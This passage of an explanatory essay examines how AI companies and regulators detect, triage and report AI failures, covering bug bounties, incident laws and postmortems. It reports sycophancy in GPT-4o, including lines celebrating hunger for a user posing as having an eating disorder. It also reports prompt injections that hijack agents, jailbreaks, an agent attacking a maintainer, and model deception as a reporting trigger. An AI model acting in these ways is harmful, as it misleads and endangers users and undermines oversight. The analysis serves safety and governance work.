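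A company could instead keep a single total and give severe errors more weight. If each counted as 1,000 ordinary ones, the fault would stand out. But somebody would have to choose the weight, and unlike separate counts, this total would let the company offset an extra overdose by correcting 1,000 wrong closing times.

### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that the product would have kept making about 20,000 errors a day without the fault. Real traffic changes with weekends, news and new customers, which makes a small rise in the total even harder to spot. A separate count of severe errors also needs a fixed baseline. If the team compares each month with the one before, 105 severe errors a day will look alarming in the first month and normal in the second. NASA's engineers similarly compared new O-ring damage with the damage they had last accepted. Calling an error rate normal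 is harmless as long as someone still knows what the errors are. Google Cloud, in a hypothetical example, uses the word for a rate of 0.05% in a service that spends half its error budget on background errors.

The standard deviation of 140 is also correct only if errors are independent, but one faulty document can spoil many answers at once. If errors came in groups of ten, the standard deviation would be about 440, and the number of errors added by the fault would be less than a quarter of that. Grouping would also make the severe count vary more, so an alarm set at 15 would go off too often, though a jump to 105 would still be hard to miss.

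The most demanding assumption is that the company has a category for the new fault and a way to sort cases into it. A category defined by a known cause, such as "wrong leaflet", won't cover faults with a new cause. One defined by harm, such as "dose above the stated maximum", covers overdoses whatever their cause, but not kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

Nobody checks a million answers by hand, and staff who read a random 1,000 each day would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 105 severe errors. They would have to read nearly 30,000 to raise that to 95%. Automatically comparing every recommended dose with the leaflet would do much better, and so would customers' reports. Even if only one severe error in 20 led to a report, reports would rise from about one every four days to five a day. But support staff would have to record them as severe, which depends on how each worker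 decides what is worth raising.

### When a reviewer should raise an alarm

Signal detection theory describes how to make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives airport baggage screening and the reading of mammograms as examples. The theory treats the evidence in each case as a single number. Serious cases tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is

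c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(P(N) / P(S)) × (C_FA / C_M)]

and the share of serious anomalies that the reviewer catches is Φ(d′ − c). The symbols have these meanings:

- c is the threshold, the score above which the reviewer raises an alarm. Scores are in standard deviations above the average harmless anomaly.
- d′, or "d prime", is sensitivity, the distance between the average serious and average harmless scores in standard deviations.
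- P(S) is the probability that an anomaly is serious, before the reviewer looks at it, and P(N) is the probability that it is harmless.
- C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_M is the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right decision.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, shown one serious and one harmless anomaly, would pick out the serious one about 92% of the time. If half of all anomalies are serious and the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero, so c = 1 and the reviewer catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the serious ones.

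If only 1% of anomalies are serious, P(N)/P(S) is 99 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. The threshold rises to 1 + 4.6/2 = 3.3, and the share caught falls to Φ(−1.3), about 10%. The reviewer's skill and the available evidence are the same as before, but the reviewer now rightly requires much stronger evidence before judging an anomaly serious.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio inside the logarithm becomes 99/100. The threshold drops back to almost exactly 1, and the reviewer again catches about 84% of failures.

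The effect is easier to see with 10,000 anomalies, of which 100 are serious. The costs below count one false alarm as one unit.

| What the reviewer does | Serious ones caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every report | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Uses the threshold for equal costs | 10 | 5 | 95 | 9,000 |
| Uses the threshold for costly misses | 84 | 1,580 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

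If a false alarm and a miss are treated as equally bad, the best possible reviewer does hardly better than someone who closes every report unread. Inattention can therefore result from correct reasoning that gives these errors the wrong weights. A support worker may correctly estimate that 99% of odd answers are harmless. A false alarm lengthens the worker's queue and irritates a manager, while a miss hurts a customer the worker will probably never hear about. Telling the worker to be more careful doesn't change these consequences. The company could instead thank people for false alarms, or require them to pass on every dosing error without first judging how serious it is.

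The formula gives the best decision for someone who knows all these quantities, but people only approximate it. Landy reports that when serious cases are rare, or one mistake is worse than the other, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. A reviewer who expects 1% of anomalies to be serious might therefore catch more than 10% of the serious ones. Boredom or fear could also lead a worker to close the same tickets, so the calculation can't show why any particular worker does it.

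Better evidence would reduce both misses and false alarms. If the support screen displayed the leaflet beside the chatbot's answer, sensitivity might rise from 2 to 3. With a miss still counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer would catch 93 of the 100 serious anomalies instead of 84, and false alarms would fall from about 1,580 to 670.

### The cost of investigating everything

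Someone has to investigate all 1,580 false alarms to catch the 84 serious anomalies, and that takes time even if a child's safety seems to justify the effort. Google's *Being On-Call* puts the average time for an incident at six hours, including finding the causes, the repair and the postmortem, and concludes that an engineer can handle at most two in a 12-hour shift. At that rate, the 1,660 or so alarms in the example would take about 10,000 hours. Most false alarms would take far less time, but even at ten minutes each they would add up to about 260 hours, in which the same people could have fixed some of the causes.

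Investigating too much can also make people miss more failures. Google warns that engineers who receive too many pages start to skim or ignore them, including those for real problems, much as needless alarms slowed the hospital nurses. It advises teams never to send an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except for some security checks. With a badly chosen rule, such as alerting engineers whenever errors reach 0.1% over ten minutes on a service with a 99.9% target, they could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the target.

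The team that runs Bigtable, one of Google's storage systems, had a target for average response time, and the slowest 5% of requests often pushed the average over the limit. The team spent so long sorting through email alerts and pages that it often missed the problems that affected users. It temporarily switched to a target that ignored the slowest quarter of requests, turned off the email alerts, and used the time this freed to repair the underlying faults. Google believes the service improved faster as a result, though it gives no figures.

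The Bigtable team tolerated more failure for a while so that it could fix the cause and, by its own account, focused more on the failures that mattered. NASA also tolerated more damage over time, but it kept flying with the weakness in the joints. A company that raises its tolerated failure rate could show that it is doing what the Bigtable team did by setting a date for lowering the rate again and naming the repairs it will make before then.

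An organization can record an anomaly without waking anyone, so Google's rule against alerts for odd behaviour need not conflict with the advice to be preoccupied with failure. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* allows three outcomes: a page for something that needs action now, a ticket for something that needs it within days, and a log entry for later examination. It advises against emailing alerts in the hope that someone will notice the important ones, because people eventually stop reading them. For an AI company, one suspected overdose could justify a page, while a strange but harmless answer could go into the log. Someone would still have to read a sample of the log, or the reports in it would go unnoticed.

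Separate counts also produce false alarms. A company that tracked 1,000 combinations of topic and customer group, each with an alarm at three standard deviations, would get more than one a day by chance alone. It would do better to keep a few counts for the worst harms and use the more detailed breakdown to investigate once something looks wrong.

The company also needs to know whether its reviewers are catching errors. Their approval rate can't distinguish excellent reviewing from none. If 2% of answers are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, yet LeadDev argues that people who approve more than about 95% of an AI system's outputs are only confirming them. The company could measure the reviewing directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

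A company can also make false alarms less disruptive. LeadDev recommends that the engineer on duty be able to switch off a single AI feature at three in the morning without releasing new software or waking a colleague. If the pharmacy chain had such a switch for dosing questions, a false alarm would do little more than make some customers wait longer. A lower C_FA reduces the threshold in the formula, so acting on weaker evidence becomes reasonable.

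## What written rules count as an incident

A support worker who files the overdose under "hallucination" is choosing from a list that somebody else wrote. AI companies and governments write similar lists. A company's bug-bounty rules set out which flaws it will pay people to report, and a reporting law sets out which events a company must disclose to the government. These documents are good evidence of what an organization has prepared to notice, but weak evidence of what its staff do. A published policy doesn't show whether an engineer spent a week on a strange answer that no rule covers, or whether a colleague closed a report that should have counted under the rules.

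### What bug bounties leave out

The bounty programmes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not list ordinary wrong answers among the flaws they pay for. All three companies also exclude most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safeguards should block. Their rules on prompt injection differ more.

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded all problems with the content of a model's answers. According to a news report on its launch, OpenAI thought that such problems "do not fit well within a bug bounty program". In March 2026, it opened a second programme for AI-specific safety flaws (OpenAI, 2026). This programme pays for a prompt injection if the attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time.

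An attack that works less than half the time can still be dangerous. If an attack works 20% of the time and the attacker sends it to ten people whose agents read it, the chance that at least one agent obeys is about 89%. The 50% rule is still useful because engineers can confirm a reliable attack quickly and tell whether their fix stopped it.

Until October 2025, Google handled AI flaws under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which excluded hallucinations and anything Google already knew about. It then moved AI flaws to a dedicated programme. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the programme and directed reports of content problems to the feedback button inside each product, because the button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

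Google pays for a prompt injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account, according to heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, which is too broad.

Anthropic limits its main bug bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. The policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days but sets no deadline for answering those emails.

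| Company | Wrong answers | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not listed, but a flaw with a direct path to harm and a specific remedy may qualify | Excluded, with private programmes for some | Pays if it hijacks another person's agent, causes harm and works at least half the time |
| Google | Excluded; users report them inside the product | Excluded; users report them inside the product | Pays if the victim can't see it and it changes their account |
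| Anthropic | Excluded; people report them by email | Excluded; people report them by email, with separate programmes for some | Not mentioned by name |

The exclusions are easy to defend. A security hole usually has a cause that engineers can find and fix, whereas anyone can get a chatbot to say something false within minutes. A company that paid for every false answer would keep paying for examples of a problem it already knows about. Google's argument for the feedback button also holds in the pharmacy example, because an engineer could use a record of the model version to connect the error to Monday's update. But the button would mix the father's report with complaints about tone and closing times, whereas a bounty programme at least guarantees that a security engineer reads each report.

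Over the past two years the companies have made exceptions for the jailbreaks they fear most. In May 2025 Anthropic was running an invite-only bounty for jailbreaks. On 22 May it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, according to an update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on many different requests. In July 2026 OpenAI made its own bounty for biological jailbreaks an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

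Anthropic has also invited researchers to report jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills in its model Claude Fable 5, and has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating them. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Reviewers may raise the calculated score but may not lower it, which removes one way to downplay a problem.

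The same jailbreak's severity score can fall to zero over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model that someone tricks into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores zero now that every scanner detects it, even though the model behaves identically. The score is a sensible measure of danger, but it would be a poor measure of whether the safeguards work, because they failed in both cases.

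These exceptions give the most dangerous jailbreaks their own channel even though the company excludes jailbreaks as a class, roughly as a dashboard might count severe errors separately. None of the programmes has a comparable channel for dangerous hallucinations, though OpenAI's clause about direct paths to harm might cover an answer that gives a wrong dose.

### Known issues

In November 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Google listed two prompt-injection flaws in Antigravity, its AI coding tool, as "known issues". Text on a web page could make the tool leak data or run an attacker's code. Google said it was working on fixes, but researchers could not earn a reward for reporting either flaw because Google already knew about both.

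Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its coding tool, Claude Code. While it works on a general fix for flaws that let commands bypass the tool's permission prompt, it expects to close many new reports of them as duplicates. Closing these reports saves effort if the fix covers every case, but it could also hide a flaw with a different cause, much as NASA's "in-family" label led people to treat an unusual foam strike as a familiar one.

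The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had reported several related flaws in Antigravity, made a general accusation against AI vendors in his December 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that they let a language model's output trigger consequential actions even though that output is unreliable, especially when an attacker has supplied part of the model's input. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers relax, and some stop having a person check the actions because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they have mistaken the lack of a successful attack for good security. Willison, who recommended the essay, had long worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused a loss that made headlines.

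A vendor could reply that publishing an unsolved weakness is not ignoring it. If nobody can fully fix prompt injection, a list of known issues gives customers the information they need to decide whether to use the product. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a security risk.

The reply doesn't address Rehberger's charge, which is about habit rather than secrecy. NASA documented O-ring erosion thoroughly and kept flying the shuttle. How much a vendor lets its product do while the issue stays open would distinguish candour from normalization. A company that lists an injection flaw and requires a person to approve every risky action is managing the flaw. If it later drops the approval because no customer has complained, it is doing what Rehberger describes. Anyone could check for this by comparing the default permissions in successive versions of a product,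 but not by reading a list of exclusions.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether written criteria would catch real AI incidents. Drawing on AI laws and on reporting rules from fields such as public health and finance, they designed a framework that puts eight questions to each incident:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
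2. Does it fall outside the rules' scope, as military uses may?
3. Is it one of a few types that always require escalation? These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
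5. What kind of harm did it do, and was the harm severe?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems might share?

The outcome could be "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if countries should share information or offer support, or "discard". The bar for escalation in this sense is much higher than for passing a report to a manager.

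Five of the ten incidents led to escalation. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage. In another, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. The others were mental-health crises among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of propaganda sites that planted material for AI models to learn from. Two more incidents led to alerts. One involved an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, that contained email addresses and password-like tokens. The other involved an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code.

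The framework excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the use of AI to select military targets, which was outside its scope. It also excluded a case in which OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the framework's first question because AI had not caused the shooting. Excluding it is logical for a framework about harm from AI, but the rules were also designed to catch missed warnings, and this was the only case that consisted of one.

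Two of the five escalations relied on judgement rather than the written threshold. Neither the Grok images nor the mental-health crises reached level 4, the severity needed at the fifth question, in any single category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework had no rule for adding categories together. Gomez and colleagues still judged each severe enough when they considered the cases as a group, and they may well be right. They hand-picked only ten incidents, so the results can show how a rule fails but not how often. They also applied the criteria themselves, and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

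### What the reporting laws require

Gomez and colleagues traced the failures to four patterns in the design of current rules, citing laws in California and the European Union. New York has since finished amending a law closely modelled on California's.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. The RAISE Act has the same four reporting triggers as SB 53, according to an encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

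| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | The same four events | An AI incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
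| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | For high-risk systems, normally 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruptions, under Article 73 |
| Near misses | No general duty, but deception needs no injury | No general duty, but deception needs no injury | No general duty |
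| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since 2024, with duties applying in stages |

The deadlines are less strict than they look because the clock starts only after somebody has recognized the event. California counts from "discovering the critical safety incident". In New York, the governor's memo, reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counted the 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If engineers spend three months treating a fault as normal and then change their minds, the company could still report on time. Both states also require the report to explain why the event qualifies (IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists this requirement for New York), so somebody has to be ready to argue that it does.

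### Waiting for harm, and counting it one case at a time

Most triggers in written rules require harm to have happened. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues want immediate escalation when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and its result. International health rules already work this way for smallpox, requiring countries to report even a single case.

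SB 53's text mostly supports their reading. Of its four triggers, only deception by the model requires no harm, and even then the behaviour must have materially increased catastrophic risk outside a test designed to provoke it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives nearly identical wording for New York. The 24-hour rule doesn't extend coverage to near misses, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

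The California text is narrower on stolen weights than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote a version that includes property damage, but the definition that governs reports to the state covers only death and bodily injury. Under that definition, the theft of a model would not require a report if nobody had yet been hurt.

The California Legislature also provided for earlier warnings in two ways, separately from incident reports. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger, and they may not retaliate against employees who report such a danger to the attorney general. An engineer who saw an alarming near miss could therefore lawfully report it even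 though the company had no duty to do so.

Another weakness is judging each incident separately. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One such image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while the whole set scores 4 or 5. California defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident" and has no rule for combining several. By contrast, the EU's rules for digital failures at financial firms require companies to combine incidents with the same root cause. The pharmacy chain would need a rule like that if its faulty leaflet lookup gave sixty families each a slightly different wrong dose.

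Gomez and colleagues also object to thresholds that nobody can apply. To use the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one and identify a sign of that breach in its own data. California sets clearer thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but these would miss a breach that caused 10,000 people documented psychological harm. The financial rules fall between the two, with triggers such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

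That criticism of California is fair for the example, but the figures of 50 people and $1 billion apply only to the triggers about catastrophic harm and deception, because they are part of the definition of catastrophic risk. A single injury counts as an incident if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control.

None of these rules would require a report about the pharmacy's chatbot. The father checked the box and didn't give the dose, and no AI law that Gomez and colleagues examined makes near misses reportable. If he had given the dose and his daughter had died, California's law, on any ordinary reading, still would not have required a report, because a wrong answer is neither a theft nor a loss of control, and one death is far below 50. The EU's definition covers a single death, if the reporting duty applies to that kind of system.

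Legislators had reasons to define incidents so narrowly. SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, and they wrote in its opening findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A state office that received a report of every wrong dose might also start skimming the reports, as overloaded engineers do with pager alerts. California partly makes up for the narrow definition by letting the public report critical incidents and by encouraging voluntary reports about smaller models. Companies can also set broader incident criteria for their own staff, as OpenAI recently did.

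### Expecting a known harm at a stated level

The remaining pattern is what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, low-level harms that continue across a large population with no single event to report. Their main example is psychological harm from talking to chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental-health emergency. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude that found a severe potential for disempowering the user in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and a rise in that share between late 2024 and late 2025.

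A rule written for events handles ongoing harm badly. If the harm's presence is enough to trigger an alarm, the alarm never stops and people ignore it; otherwise, nobody raises one.

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which an organization states how much of a known harm it expects and acts when the rate, severity or distribution changes. Banks do this with fraud, which they can't eliminate, by comparing losses with a baseline and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, developers would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things. The companies would then monitor continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, as they do now. The thresholds would be set after that.

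Suppose 700 million people use a chatbot each week and 0.07% of them, or 490,000, show signs of a crisis. The company checks a random million users every week, so it expects to find about 700 such people, with a standard deviation of about 26. It normally judges 70 of them to be in immediate danger, and another count shows that 70 are under 18. The standard deviation of each of these smaller counts is about 8. The company investigates any count that rises by more than three standard deviations. Three different updates might then have these effects:

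| What changes after the update | Total found | Count that changes | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 790 | Total, from 700 to 790 | 3.4 |
| Severity | 700 | Immediate danger, from 70 to 110 | 4.8 |
| Distribution | 700 | Under 18, from 70 to 120 | 6.0 |

Each update would start an investigation, even though the total stays the same in two of the three cases. All three would have easily passed under an error budget of 0.1%.

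A change in a figure is also easier to interpret than the figure itself. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who were already ill, so we can't tell from the figure of 490,000 how many of them the chatbot harmed. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody could determine whether the chatbot had caused harm in an individual conversation. But the number of ill people in the world is unlikely to jump in the week of an update, so a jump in the figure that week would probably be due to the update. The company could be more certain if it first gave the update to a randomly chosen half of its users and compared the two halves.

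The method depends on a fixed baseline, as does a separate count of severe errors. If the rate grew by 1% a week and the company compared each week only with the one before, it would expect seven extra cases, far too few to notice. After a year, the weekly number of people in crisis would have risen from 490,000 to about 820,000. If the company instead compared each week with the original baseline, the expected count would cross the alarm threshold after 11 weeks.

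The detector also has to be accurate. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy users, it would add about 1,000 false cases to the 700 real ones, and a small change to the detector could look like a change in people's health.

The main objection to using a baseline is that whoever sets it can set it too high. If the company in this example declared 0.1% normal, it would expect 1,000 cases in its sample and investigate only if it found more than about 1,095. The true rate could rise by more than half, affecting over 270,000 more people a week, before the company was likely to investigate. Even an honest baseline has a milder form of this problem, because it is usually the product's failure rate when measurement began. Similarly, NASA ended its 1997 investigation of foam loss once the loss had returned to the level NASA was used to.

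Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories and monitoring, developers will set their own baselines implicitly, and nobody will examine how those baselines differ. They add that developers hold nearly all the data and have the least incentive to report what it contains. Combining data from several companies would make an unusually high baseline easier to spot, but it would not help if every company's baseline were too high.

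A regulator could set an absolute limit as well as a baseline, so that a harm above the limit would require action even if its level had not changed. It could also let companies lower a baseline freely but raise one only with a published reason. But that rule gives a company a motive to delay improvements until after the first year if it expects that year's figures to bind it later. Setting the first baseline from several companies' data would weaken that motive, since no single company could gain much by waiting.

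## What AI companies' reviews of product failures show

Outsiders learn what staff do about a particular fault mostly from the reviews that companies publish afterwards. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several reviews about models or AI tools that kept running but behaved badly.

### When the tests looked good

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. When one user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

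Some of the expert testers who tried the model before launch felt that it was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI studied their reactions. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

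OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so the testers could not support their vague unease with a score to compare with the other scores. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Flattery can improve all of these measures. OpenAI had also just started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it believes helped weaken the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Both the training and the test could therefore favor flattery. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing what they approved of.

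OpenAI's launch rules also gave different failures different weight. Safety tests, mostly for malicious use, could block a launch. OpenAI was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress. People expect chatbots to hallucinate, so this difference fits the worry that expected failures receive less attention. But OpenAI did not explain the difference, and may have thought the measurements were too imprecise to justify stopping a release.

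Otherwise, the review describes excessive trust in tests more than resignation to failure. Nothing in it suggests that anyone dismissed the testers' concerns on the grounds that models are always a little odd. OpenAI did expect the update to be subtle and so did not announce it proactively, which left users to work out that something had changed.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good.

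### Complaints that looked like normal variation

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like "normal performance variation". This is a direct published example of expected variation hiding faults in an AI product.

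Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's postmortem, dates the start of a routing error to 5 August. At first, the error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share of misrouted requests rose, peaking at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

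Some invented figures show why the early complaints would not have stood out. Suppose users complain about 5% of correctly routed answers and 10% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of answers misrouted, the overall complaint rate would rise from 5% to 5.04%. At the peak of the misrouting, it would be only 5.8%.

The share of requests also understated how many people were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports seemed to conflict.

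On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began causing Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic found and reversed this fault in eight days, compared with 30 days for the routing error. Stray Thai characters are hard to mistake for normal variation, which may explain part of the difference. But the routing error was also very small for most of those 30 days, and Anthropic fixed it six days after it grew.

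The remaining fault was in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for a chip. It sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault came and went depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt anyway, so a fault like this is easy to mistake for ordinary randomness. Anthropic had also accidentally hidden the fault with a workaround that engineers added for a related problem in December 2024. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause.

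Anthropic had earlier given a good reason to doubt such complaints. After Claude 3 came out in 2024, some users insisted it had got worse. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, replied that the model was a file that never changed, loaded on identical servers, and said, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." The file may well have stayed the same in 2025 too, but the faults were in the routing, the settings and the compiler. An engineer who knew the model had not changed could easily have concluded that its answers had not changed either.

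Expectation was one of several obstacles, and even someone who took every complaint seriously would have struggled to find the cause. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users described. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic also had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes, so when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change.

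Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened a formal incident in the week before 9 September, about four weeks after the routing error began. In it, the company credits detailed user reports with helping to identify the bugs.

### The same explanation seven months later

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes and again describes early reports as "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback".

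One of the changes was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default, because long delays were making the program appear frozen. It told users about the change and reversed it on 7 April after they objected. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing showed no decline. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

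The third change contained a bug. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to save users money by clearing Claude's old reasoning when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear it once but cleared it again on every turn, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices as it worked.

Human reviewers, automated tests and Anthropic employees using the product all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Staff who tried the tool and saw nothing wrong had some evidence that the complaints didn't reflect a real fault, but they were not using quite the same product as the people complaining.

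At least one user supported her complaint with data. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a public report based on 6,852 Claude Code sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She blamed updates from February in the report's title, but the earliest change in Anthropic's review dates from 4 March. She may have dated the decline too early, or something may have changed in February that the review does not cover.

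OpenAI had faced similar complaints about its own coding tool, Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported on 31 October that the team had found no "conclusive large issue" behind them, only several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour. At least one fault remained after that investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes a security change, first released on 1 October, that altered the settings Codex passed to the programs it ran. Some of those programs then fell back to a different way of working without showing an error, so users could report little more than that Codex felt slow. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and a fix followed the next day.

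OpenAI's conclusion could still be right, since this fault affected only certain setups. But when a team attributes complaints to many small causes, complaints from a small cause that nobody has found will also seem explained.

### Goblins

A fault can also escape investigation because it seems too trivial to matter. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers asked staff to check those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but that this "did not look especially alarming" at the time.

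Mentions of goblins became more common a few months later with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

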